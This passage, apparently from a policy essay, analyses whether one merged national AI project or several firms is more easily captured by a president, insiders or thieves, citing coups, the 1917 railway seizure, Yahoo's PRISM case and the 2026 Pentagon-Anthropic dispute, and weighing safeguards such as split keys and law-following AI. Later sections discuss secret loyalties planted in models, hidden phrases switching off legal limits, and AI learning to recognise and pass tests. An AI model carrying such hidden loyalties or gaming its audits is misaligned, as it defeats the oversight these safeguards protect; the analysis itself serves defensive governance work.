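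Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, give people outside the leading laboratories another defence. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six by a stricter test. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber offence and defence, the gap was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

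A captor who took every leading American laboratory would therefore still face opponents who could use a published model several months old, if they had enough compute to run it. If his plan took a year, then before he finished they might have a model as good as the one he started with. But he could keep training better models, and he might need only a few weeks with an exceptional hacking tool.

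The true gaps may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading firms don't always release their best models. A captor inside a firm could use an unreleased model months before any public test included it.

The gaps could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. At ten times the current pace, a seven-week gap would equal about 20 points instead of two, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Forethought worries that this could give the leading project overwhelming power even without a merger. It suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. These measures would preserve the equal rivals that the case for several firms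 depends on.

### The prize and the protection

A merger could raise or lower *p*. The chance of a successful capture is the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A single project would be a bigger prize, so people would probably try harder and more often to take it, but it could also be better protected.

A single project could have excellent security and still be more likely to be captured than an ordinary firm, because many more people would want to capture it. In the example, there is a 50% chance that someone tries to capture the project and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds, so the overall chance of capture is 10%. An ordinary firm might face only a 10% chance of an attempt but a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds, which gives 5%.

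Comparisons like this should hold the model's abilities constant. A commenter objected that Davidson and Hadshar compared a strong merged project with several weaker firms at the same date. If all of them eventually build the same system, the commenter argued, thieves will want it equally in either case, and the merged project will guard it better. One of the two authors replied that China would infer from the merger how important the United States considered AI, and would attack more seriously as a result. A domestic captor might draw the same conclusion, and would also gain more from an identical model if no other American firm had one.

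### When one capture leads to another

The model assumes that, apart from a common cause, the firms are captured independently. In practice, a captor could use the first firm's AI model to break into the others, or use its staff to recruit their friends elsewhere.

Suppose that once any firm has fallen, each of the other four has a 30% chance of falling too. The chance that at least two of them fall is then 34.8%. There is a 21.9% chance that a separate effort starts the chain, so the chance of losing three or more firms rises from 3.1% to 10.6%, which is slightly worse than the single project. The chance of losing all five hardly changes, at 3.2%.

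The first capture could also make later ones less likely. If the remaining firms heard about it, they could change their passwords, check their training data and warn the public. The connections between firms would therefore help a captor who acted quickly and secretly but hurt a clumsy one.

Firms can also share weaknesses before anyone attacks. If they rent compute from the same cloud company, whoever controls that company can cut them all off. If they use the same auditor, bribing that auditor might hide problems at all five. Such dependence raises *c*, which accounts for almost all of the chance that every firm is captured. At *c* = 10%, the chance that all five firms are captured equals the chance that the single project is captured.

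### Different captors face different odds

Separate firms offer the most protection against insiders. An engineer at one company has no access to the others' weights, so for him *c* is close to zero. The chance that separate insiders take three or more of the five firms is then about 0.1%. A rebellious general would also have difficulty, because he would have to send troops to several companies' offices and data centres at once.

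A president can reach all five firms with one order, so *c* is much higher for him. He already commands a consolidated project, so *p* becomes the chance that he both wants to misuse it and gets past the people who are supposed to check him.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a president wants to misuse frontier AI to stay in power. If he runs a single project, he might have a 50% chance of succeeding, which gives the 10% in the example. With five private firms, he would first have to make unwilling companies obey him, and they could sue or complain in public. If his chance of succeeding were then 15%, the overall chance would be 3%, the figure used for *c*.

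The gap between 50% and 15% comes entirely from the companies' ability to resist. If Congress gave him clear authority to direct their work in secret, his chance of success against five firms might rise to nearly 50%. Having separate firms would then still protect the country from an ambitious engineer, but it would offer very little protection from him.

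## Whether one project is easier to capture than several: the record

Nobody is known to have captured a frontier AI laboratory, so there are no direct figures for how often several would resist or one order would capture them all. The nearest evidence comes from armies, railways, telephone and internet companies, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

### Rival forces and coups

Rulers who fear their own army often build a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who studies it, told Hamilton College that the second force reports to the regime separately from the army and has access to the places that coup plotters would try to seize.

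De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on security forces in many countries over time with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. This could be because officers in separate forces rarely meet, which might make it hard for plotters to recruit them all in advance. Or members of the second force might resist because they expect the new regime to demote or disband them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, the sixteen cases (twelve failed coups and four successful ones) supported the second explanation much more strongly.

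But De Bruin did not find fewer coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. She thinks new forces anger the regular army, but says she can't rule out that rulers create them when they already have reason to expect a coup. Attempts became more likely after rulers set up popular militias or intelligence services, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. She also found that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war if there is an armed force to oppose it.

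*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups by 1970, the year Hafez al-Asad took power, and he was still in power when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein was also still in power, despite losing a war in 1991. These regimes kept second armies, which only had to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, not to win a civil war. The Saudis stationed part of their National Guard between Riyadh and the regular army for this purpose.

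These rulers also gave key posts to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. Quinlivan's cases therefore can't show how much the rival forces contributed. However, *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that these methods extend a ruler's time in office but leave the risk of a coup high.

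De Bruin's research therefore suggests that rival forces make an attempt less likely to work but may briefly make one more likely to happen.

### How far AI firms resemble armies

Counterbalancing protects rulers from their generals, as the Republican Guard protected Saddam, but it does little to protect a country from a ruler who commands both forces. Private AI firms, by contrast, answer to their own shareholders and customers, so they could in principle resist a president too. De Bruin's results can't show whether they would, because she studied attempts to overthrow rulers, not self-coups.

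AI firms also can't stop tanks. A rival laboratory could give the opposition a good model, help repair hacked networks or tell the public what it knew. Such help might be decisive if the captor depended on hacking or propaganda, but it would be much less useful against soldiers who had already surrounded the legislature.

The managers of a rival laboratory might resist because they expect a captor to close it or take its compute, just as a guardsman expects a new regime to disband his unit. The captor could promise to leave the laboratory alone and give it government contracts. But the managers would have reason to doubt him, because a laboratory with an equally good model would remain a threat to him.

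De Bruin's finding about new forces suggests that keeping existing firms separate may be safer than creating a rival to a national project later. If Congress founded a second project, the managers of the first would lose influence and might act while they were still ahead. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) likewise starts from the view that a dictator's success in dividing his forces depends partly on timing, because the army may retaliate.

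### The railway seizure of 1917

In April 1917, the month the United States entered the First World War, railway executives formed a board to coordinate their lines voluntarily. They pooled some freight cars but couldn't do much more without the government's help, and the system struggled under wartime traffic. On 26 December, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. Wilson (1917) argued in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that the war required the country to organise its transport under a single authority.

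In his proclamation, Wilson (1917) seized every general railway system in the continental United States, along with its terminals, telegraph lines and coastal ships. He left out street railways. The seizure took effect at noon on 28 December "without further act or notice", so officials didn't have to serve an order on each company. Wilson put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

One signature was enough for the US government to take hundreds of railway companies. McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, counted 2,905 companies that had owned or controlled the country's railways at the end of 1916, with about 1.7 million employees. Only 185 of them ran major systems, and nearly half existed mainly to serve a particular factory or industry. McAdoo soon gave some of the small lines back. According to the encyclopedia article *Railroad Administration, U.S.*, the government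 eventually controlled 532 properties.

The companies could contest their compensation but not the seizure. Wilson proposed to guarantee each company its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. *Government Will Furnish Equipment* (1917), a newspaper report from the following day, explained that a company could reject this offer and have an arbitrating body decide the amount. Since the guarantee removed much of the financial risk of the war, many owners had little reason to resist. Some states objected to losing control of railway rates, but in 1919 the Supreme Court ruled against North Dakota when it tried to enforce its own rates.

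At first, Wilson let the companies' boards and officers keep running the trains. McAdoo ended this arrangement within seven months, arguing that "no man can serve two masters". He told the companies' officers that they had no part in government operations, and he made his own managers, many of them from the same companies, give up their company posts. He also merged ticket offices and pooled repair shops. A government takeover of AI laboratories could go the same way. The laboratories could keep their managers for the first few months, then lose them once officials had learned who was indispensable.

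The government returned the railways to private control on 1 March 1920, after 26 months (National Archives, *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*). Congress had promised in 1918 to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty (National Constitution Center). This promise was easier to keep because the railway companies still existed as separate corporations, with officers to look after their owners' interests. If the government merged several AI laboratories into one organisation and dissolved the original companies, Congress would have no companies to return the laboratories to.

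Wilson took the railways lawfully and openly, after Congress had declared war and authorised the seizure, and he used the trains for the war. But the seizure shows that having many companies offers almost no protection against a president with a suitable law. President Truman did something similar in August 1950, when he used one order to take a list of railways during a labour dispute, as the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* records. The government kept them for about 21 months, until May 1952. Truman also seized steel mills in April 1952, but the companies got them back after 55 days. They won because the Supreme Court found no legal authority for the seizure, and a single steel company could have won on the same argument.

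### Qwest and the telephone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted records of Americans' telephone calls, including who had called whom and when. USA Today reported in May 2006 that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied them and that Qwest, the main local telephone company in 14 mostly western states, had refused. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive in 2001, said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority and had declined when he learned that it didn't.

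Verizon and BellSouth denied the report, and USA Today later said it couldn't confirm that either had a contract with the NSA to provide the records. Nacchio also had an obvious interest in looking like a victim. He was facing insider trading charges when his lawyer spoke, and he later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him in 2007. Still, his lawyer's account of the refusal matched what the newspaper's sources said.

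If the report is accurate, Qwest kept its own customers' records out of the programme for as long as it refused. It didn't stop the NSA from collecting other companies' records or warn the public. The refusal became public more than four years later, and only because journalists were already investigating the surveillance.

### Yahoo's secret case

In August 2007, Congress passed a law that let officials order internet companies to hand over the messages of people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused because it thought the orders were unconstitutional. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and won in April 2008, and Yahoo appealed.

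While Yahoo appealed, the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day and double the daily amount every week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). The first week would have cost $1.75 million. After *n* weeks, the total would have been:

$1.75 million × (2^*n* − 1)

That comes to about $1.8 billion after ten weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, more than Yahoo's revenue in 2007. Yahoo began to comply after the threat, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. It lost the appeal in August. PBS reported that Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, later said the company "had to fight every step of the way".

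Yahoo's defeat also helped the government put pressure on other companies. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that officials got the court's permission to show other technology firms documents from the case, to persuade them to hand over data. A firm that resists in secret and loses can therefore make it harder for other firms to refuse.

The collection programme was called PRISM. In June 2013, newspapers published an NSA slide, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that listed the date collection from each company began.

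| Company or service | Date on the NSA slide |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 September 2007 |
| Yahoo | 12 March 2008 |
| Google | 14 January 2009 |
| Facebook | 3 June 2009 |
| PalTalk | 7 December 2009 |
| YouTube | 24 September 2010 |
| Skype | 6 February 2011 |
| AOL | 31 March 2011 |
| Apple | October 2012 |

Yahoo's date is about six weeks before the court first ruled against the company, so it may refer to a formal step rather than the first delivery of messages. Seven of the nine dates come after Yahoo lost its appeal, which fits the idea that the defeat discouraged resistance, but the NSA may also have approached those companies later for its own reasons. Several of the companies denied that the NSA had direct access to their servers and said they gave it data only when the law required it.

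Yahoo delayed its own compliance by several months and made the government defend the law before judges, but it couldn't tell its users. The appeal court published an edited version of its decision in January 2009 without naming the company. Yahoo's part in the case became public in 2013, a week after the first reports about PRISM, according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*. The court didn't begin to release most of the roughly 1,500 pages of documents until September 2014.

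Refusals like these would be less useful against a president who wanted to misuse an AI model. Each telephone or email company had information that the others didn't, so every refusal left a gap. Frontier models are much closer to being interchangeable, so a president who wanted to spy on his opponents might need only one company's model to read the data, even though he would need to collect it from many companies.

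### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon took only hours to replace Anthropic, which had refused its terms. Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. to drop its two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products about an hour before the deadline. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees that afternoon that an agreement with the Pentagon might be emerging.

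Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced after the deadline that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours later (Kahn, 2026). Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026) carries a time equivalent to 11:29 that night in Washington, so news of a replacement came less than eight hours after Trump's order. Tom's Hardware understood that OpenAI and the Pentagon still had no formal contract, so the deal was less final than the headlines suggested.

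The Pentagon had suppliers other than Anthropic. Harris and Cho note that in July 2025 it had given four American AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts with the same maximum value.

How much OpenAI gave up is disputed. Anthropic wanted to forbid fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Altman said his agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, including "human responsibility for the use of force" and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI would also add technical safeguards and send engineers to help the military use the models safely. Tom's Hardware called these conditions "functionally identical" to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected.

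Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* disagrees about weapons. It points out that Altman's wording does not ban fully autonomous weapons and is close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". This reading is more convincing because an officer can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The principle Altman described would therefore allow some weapons that Anthropic's terms would not.

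The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* also says the agreement covers all lawful purposes, which is what the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept. According to Zeale, Altman wrote that the Pentagon already reflected OpenAI's principles "in law and policy". This may explain why the Pentagon could accept those principles, since it didn't want a contractor deciding which operations were allowed. But a president can change Pentagon policy, so a limit that depends on it offers little protection against him.

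One of OpenAI's limits was harder to change with a memo. The military could use its models only on cloud networks, not on "edge" computers, which are closer to where soldiers use the models, such as the computer inside a drone. A weapon that had to keep working after losing its connection couldn't rely on a model that ran only in a distant data centre.

The existence of several AI firms helped Anthropic refuse. It had many other customers, with sales running at $14 billion a year in February, and it could explain its objections in public. It sued on 9 March, and on 26 March a judge temporarily blocked one of the designations and Trump's order to federal agencies. The public could also compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and Harris and Cho relay reports that some people uninstalled ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's agreement.

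Anthropic's refusal also hurt the government much less because there were other firms it could use. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the other companies had insisted on those terms too, the Pentagon would have found it harder to play them off against each other. But the companies had not agreed to refuse anything together, and the Pentagon soon had several other suppliers for its classified networks. A president who wanted help with something improper could also ask one company after another until one agreed.

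If the director of a single national project refused a government demand, the president could replace her instead of replacing the company. She might therefore have less power than Anthropic's chief executive had, even though her refusal would deny the government the only frontier model in the country. Anthropic's refusal was useful mainly because people heard about it, but if the national project were classified, the public might never learn why its director had left.

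The dispute is still only indirect evidence about capture. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, and Anthropic never claimed that Trump was trying to take over the laboratory. Managers who competed for an ordinary defense contract might refuse to help with a self-coup because they could go to prison if it failed.

### Why these cases can't supply the probabilities

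In these cases, separate organisations were most useful against someone who couldn't give orders to all of them. Rival forces, for example, made it harder for generals to complete a coup. Having several AI firms should likewise limit what an insider at one of them can do. The unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 didn't affect other companies' chatbots, but those companies didn't have to resist anything, so the incidents are weak evidence about a serious attempt.

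Separate organisations gave much less protection when the government had legal authority over all of them. It took over the railways with one proclamation and defeated Yahoo in a court that could have imposed ruinous fines. Qwest and Anthropic resisted more successfully, but the government hadn't obtained a court order against Qwest or used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Even in those cases, it could get much of what it wanted from other companies.

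These cases can't give a reliable success rate, because they are famous only because somebody leaked a document, sued or made an announcement. Cases in which every company quietly agreed to an improper demand may never have become public, which would make resistance look more common than it is. The record would also miss successes in which officials dropped a plan because they expected one company to expose it.

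The sample would be too small even without this problem. If separate organisations had stopped the captor in two of five comparable and independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 5% to 85%, so they could be anything from nearly useless to very effective.

The chance of common-cause capture is especially hard to estimate. In the numerical example comparing five firms with one project, a 10% chance was enough to remove the five firms' advantage against a captor who needed all of them. If the true chance were 10%, the probability of finding no such capture in *n* independent countries would be 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. Ruling out 10% would therefore take 29 comparable countries without a single common-cause capture. At present only the United States and China have several firms near the frontier, and their governments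 and laws are too different for the two to count as comparable cases.

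## Rules and designs meant to prevent capture of a single project

A government that merges its AI laboratories loses the protection that rival firms provide and has to rely on safeguards inside the project. Forethought recommends many such safeguards but admits that a powerful leader could remove a good number of them. It still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A safeguard might deter these people if removing it takes weeks of public argument, but probably not if they can cancel it privately in an afternoon. Its value therefore depends partly on whether the person it restrains can remove it, how quickly, and who would notice.

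### A project that only trains models

The law could have the project do all the country's pre-training but limit its other work to testing the models for catastrophic dangers and doing a little further training, for example to build AI agents that help with its research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices for AI services or use its best models to lobby politicians. It would also have no domestic rival to race against, though it might still race a foreign one.

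The person who suggested this design called it potentially promising but said more work was needed to show that it could reliably limit the project's power.

That doubt is reasonable, because the project would keep capable AI agents for its own research, and adapting a model for another purpose takes little compute. Suppose pre-training takes 100,000 chips for 90 days and fine-tuning takes 1,000 chips for one day. Fine-tuning would use 1/9,000 of the chip time, and inspectors who looked only for large training runs would miss it. A president could break the law by privately instructing a few engineers, and the companies would notice nothing as long as new models kept arriving.

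The design is much stronger if the companies receive the weights and run the models on their own computers. Someone who captured the project would then face several companies with nearly the same model, and those companies would notice if the next model didn't arrive. But a secret loyalty planted during pre-training might survive in every company's products, and thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

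### An international project modelled on Intelsat

A group of countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* calls it proof that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a similar organisation for AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

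The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Members would agree not to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model outside the project unless the project approved and they accepted inspection.

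Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main argument for sharing control among countries, which is that if one member's government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. The note also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

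Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which includes any country that neither trains frontier models without permission nor attacks a member. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the limits on its model spec, would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). But the draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' approval. If companies and individuals bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the rule counted only shares that carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds.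 A president could then repeal the rule against AI loyal to one person without any foreign votes.

Even with the founders' approval restored, he could act alone on anything the treaty didn't list as major. The list doesn't expressly mention who may use internal versions without safeguards or how the project divides its compute.

### What would stop the host from seizing the data centres

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, where a president could send troops to take it. MacAskill wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. He would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six agreed.

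The encryption wouldn't protect weights already decrypted to run the model, and soldiers could cut the cables before a foreign leader's shutdown signal arrived. It would be safer to use chips that stop working unless they receive fresh permission from the founders every week. A president could then use them for at most a week unless his engineers disabled the check, which they probably could if they had the chips for long enough.

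In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. Alternatively, each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy its own. But if the allies destroyed theirs, the president would still have America's chips, and the allies would lack the computers they needed to run a competing copy.

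The allies could also stop supplying chips and the machines that make them. This would be a serious threat to a president who needed to train models for years, but a much weaker one if he needed only the existing model for three months. The allies' main advantage is that they would quickly notice if he seized a shared project, though he might still misuse it secretly if no foreign staff could read the logs.

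MacAskill has become more hesitant about a single project. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that commercial pressure will lead companies to make AI follow its developers' intentions. If so, a monopoly is harder to justify, because rival private firms would be less dangerous and more likely to stay close to each other in capability. He also worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating power in one organisation.

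### Keys held by several people

A project can require several people's approval before anyone uses its most sensitive models. The footnotes to MacAskill's plan mention Shamir's secret sharing, which divides an encryption key among several holders.

Suppose the key is the number 7. An engineer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the engineer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that prevents a single point from giving any hint of the key.

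If any *k* of *n* key holders can unlock the model, a captor has to win over *k* people, and *n* − *k* + 1 people can block him by refusing. With five holders and a threshold of three, he needs three people, and any three can block him. Raising the threshold to four makes capture harder, but two absent or stubborn holders could then prevent the project from responding to a real emergency.

None of this helps if the president can replace three of the five key holders. Congress might want to give keys to its own party leaders, but the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove. A court might extend that reasoning to legislators who could block an executive project. Having a judge approve particular uses of the model would be easier to defend, since judges already issue search warrants.

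Congress could also have its own access to the model to help it examine the president's claims. Forethought recommends giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state when a capability is too dangerous to publish. These outsiders could include auditors and legislators from several parties. If Congress ran its copy on its own computers, the president couldn't end that access by giving an order to the project. He could withhold the next version, but Congress would know that he had done so.

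Dividing the key to existing weights doesn't protect the next model, because the people who train it have its weights before anyone locks them. The approval rules have to cover training too. Forethought suggests requiring more people to approve research that uses a lot of compute. But researchers have good reasons to make versions of a model without safeguards, for example to test how dangerous it could be. If they ask for 200 approvals a day, the approvers will start signing without reading. Forethought's alternative is to allow some of this work by default, log it, and later check whether it fits each person's duties. This is quicker, but a reviewer might discover misuse only after it has succeeded.

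Forethought also wants armies to buy AI systems from several suppliers whose products depend on different AI projects. A country with only one project can't fully do this. It could buy robots from five manufacturers, but if the same project's models designed and controlled them all, one secret loyalty could affect every robot. Two of Forethought's other suggestions would still work. The robots could have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI model, and different officers could command small groups of them, so that a general would need many subordinates to cooperate. A president who wanted to command the robots directly would have to change the chain of command, and the officers who lost their robots would notice.

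### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in powerful government jobs should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. It calls an agent that is loyal to its user without this limit an "AI henchman". Fear of prison deters many human officials from breaking the law, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI tax agents that choose the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of the decision.

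O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. Suing the government afterwards would be less effective, because legal immunities often protect it and its officials. They also suggest that courts could cancel regulatory orders issued by agents that don't follow the law.

Publishing an AI system's behaviour rules, including any rule against helping with coups, would make it harder for someone to weaken or remove them unnoticed. For military systems, Forethought wants several independent groups to receive the full model spec, the document that sets out these rules, and the public to receive an edited version. It also wants the AI to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. However, publication can't prove that the model a president uses in private follows the published rules.

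The AI would also need rules for actions that are legal but dangerous. Planting a secret loyalty, for example, may not be a crime. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems may follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. If a president told an AI to investigate an opponent lawfully, it might buy the opponent's location data from a broker instead of hacking his phone.

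### Who decides what the law is in an emergency

A president who attempts a self-coup will probably claim to be acting lawfully, and his lawyers may write an opinion that agrees. In February 2025, Trump signed an order making his and the attorney general's opinions on the law binding on executive-branch employees in their official duties. If government AI agents had to follow the same order, a secret opinion like those John Yoo wrote for Stellar Wind could be enough to make them comply. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress can require law-following AI without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law, but they say the argument needs to be airtight.

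The AI could instead predict what the courts would decide. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this method in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. They point out that developers also have to choose how an AI interprets legal texts, for instance by their wording or by their purpose.

In the steel seizure of 1952, an AI's behaviour would have depended on which legal authority it followed. An AI that accepted the government's legal opinion would have helped run the mills for all 55 days. One that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's decision would have refused to help on the first night. One that followed the latest court order would have stopped on 30 April, when a judge ruled against the seizure, and started again later that day, when the appeals court suspended his order.

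Forethought finds problems with every general method for interpreting an AI's rules. If the AI follows what the rules' writers meant, they could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. If it always obeys a court or committee, that body could use the AI to seize power itself. If it relies on its own judgment, it may act on a loophole that no reasonable person would accept. Forethought suggests that the AI could predict what a committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined. Forethought most confidently recommends testing the AI on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before deployment.

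A short list of forbidden acts would probably work better in a crisis than a general duty to follow the law. The AI could refuse to stop legislators from meeting or to arrest judges, whatever legal argument the president made. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, leaving human soldiers to deal with any revolt. Such rules would have made robots much less useful for keeping members out of the National Assembly in Seoul in December 2024. But they could also have a serious drawback, because the same robots might refuse to defend a legislature from an armed mob.

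### Why whoever controls training can change the rules

The strongest objection to putting rules in the AI is that someone who controls its training can remove them. *AGI and World Government* points out that a project's governing board would by default have the final say over its AI's rules, including any changes to them. A president who controlled the board could order a new version, and fine-tuning might take only days. He could even have a respectable reason, since the workshop report notes that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers relying on it.

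A test before deployment would make this harder if someone outside the president's control ran it. But the project could submit a law-following version and secretly use another. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also worry about a hidden phrase that would switch off a model's legal limits. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing what it was meant to measure. A high score might mean only that the AI had learned to recognise the test, a known problem in audits for hidden objectives.

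O'Keefe and colleagues suggest building chips that run only certified agents and having Congress require the government to use those chips. An engineer who secretly retrained a model would then also need a false certificate. A president who appointed the certifiers could get a false certificate more easily, so Congress would have to put certification outside his control and make sure he had no other large supply of chips.

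### A charter from Congress

Congress could write many of these limits into a charter, a law that creates the project and states its purpose. The charter could expressly ban using the project against domestic political opponents, and a president couldn't repeal that ban without a new law. The White House Accord, by comparison, is voluntary.

Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

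A charter could combine several legal safeguards, which a president could get round in different ways:

| Safeguard | Can a president remove it? | How quickly? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Probably, by dismissing the director | The same day | Staff, and the public if the post is public |
| Inspector general | Yes, though the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress | The same day, if he ignores the law | Congress |
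| Auditor who works for Congress | No, but he can withhold records | At once | The auditor |
| Judge's approval for sensitive uses | No, but staff could bypass it | At once, if they agree | The judge, if the court receives the logs |
| Funding that expires each year | No, because Congress has to renew it | He can't, but he can use the money he has until it runs out | The committees that control spending |

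A fixed term by itself does little to protect a director from dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a charter that allowed dismissal only for misconduct might not protect an AI project's director either.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is more independent. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can start the process of removing him. But the office can have trouble getting records. In 2002, a judge dismissed its lawsuit for information about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the office had no standing to sue. An AI project's charter could avoid some of this trouble by requiring the project to copy its logs to the auditor continuously, so that the auditor could see any gap immediately.

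A court should also receive the logs directly. If it had to rely on officials' descriptions, as the judge who knew about Stellar Wind did, someone who had taken control of the project could describe spying on the opposition as a routine security test.

### Evaluators inside the project

Outside evaluators could work at the project every day, with their own accounts and access to its records. They would see changes that an annual audit might miss. Forethought also wants a separate team to test the project's defences by trying to obtain a version of the AI without safeguards and trying to give the AI a secret loyalty. The test could include a forged request from the director, since staff who would stop an outsider might still obey their own boss.

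Evaluators can lose their independence without anyone removing them. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who had been examining Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

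In a classified AI project, a president could also have an evaluator's clearance suspended. Congress could make a suspension easier to notice by choosing evaluators from several organisations and requiring each to report separately to the auditor and a court every week. If one report didn't arrive, the auditor could ask the other evaluators why, and Congress could make the project's access to compute depend on getting an answer.
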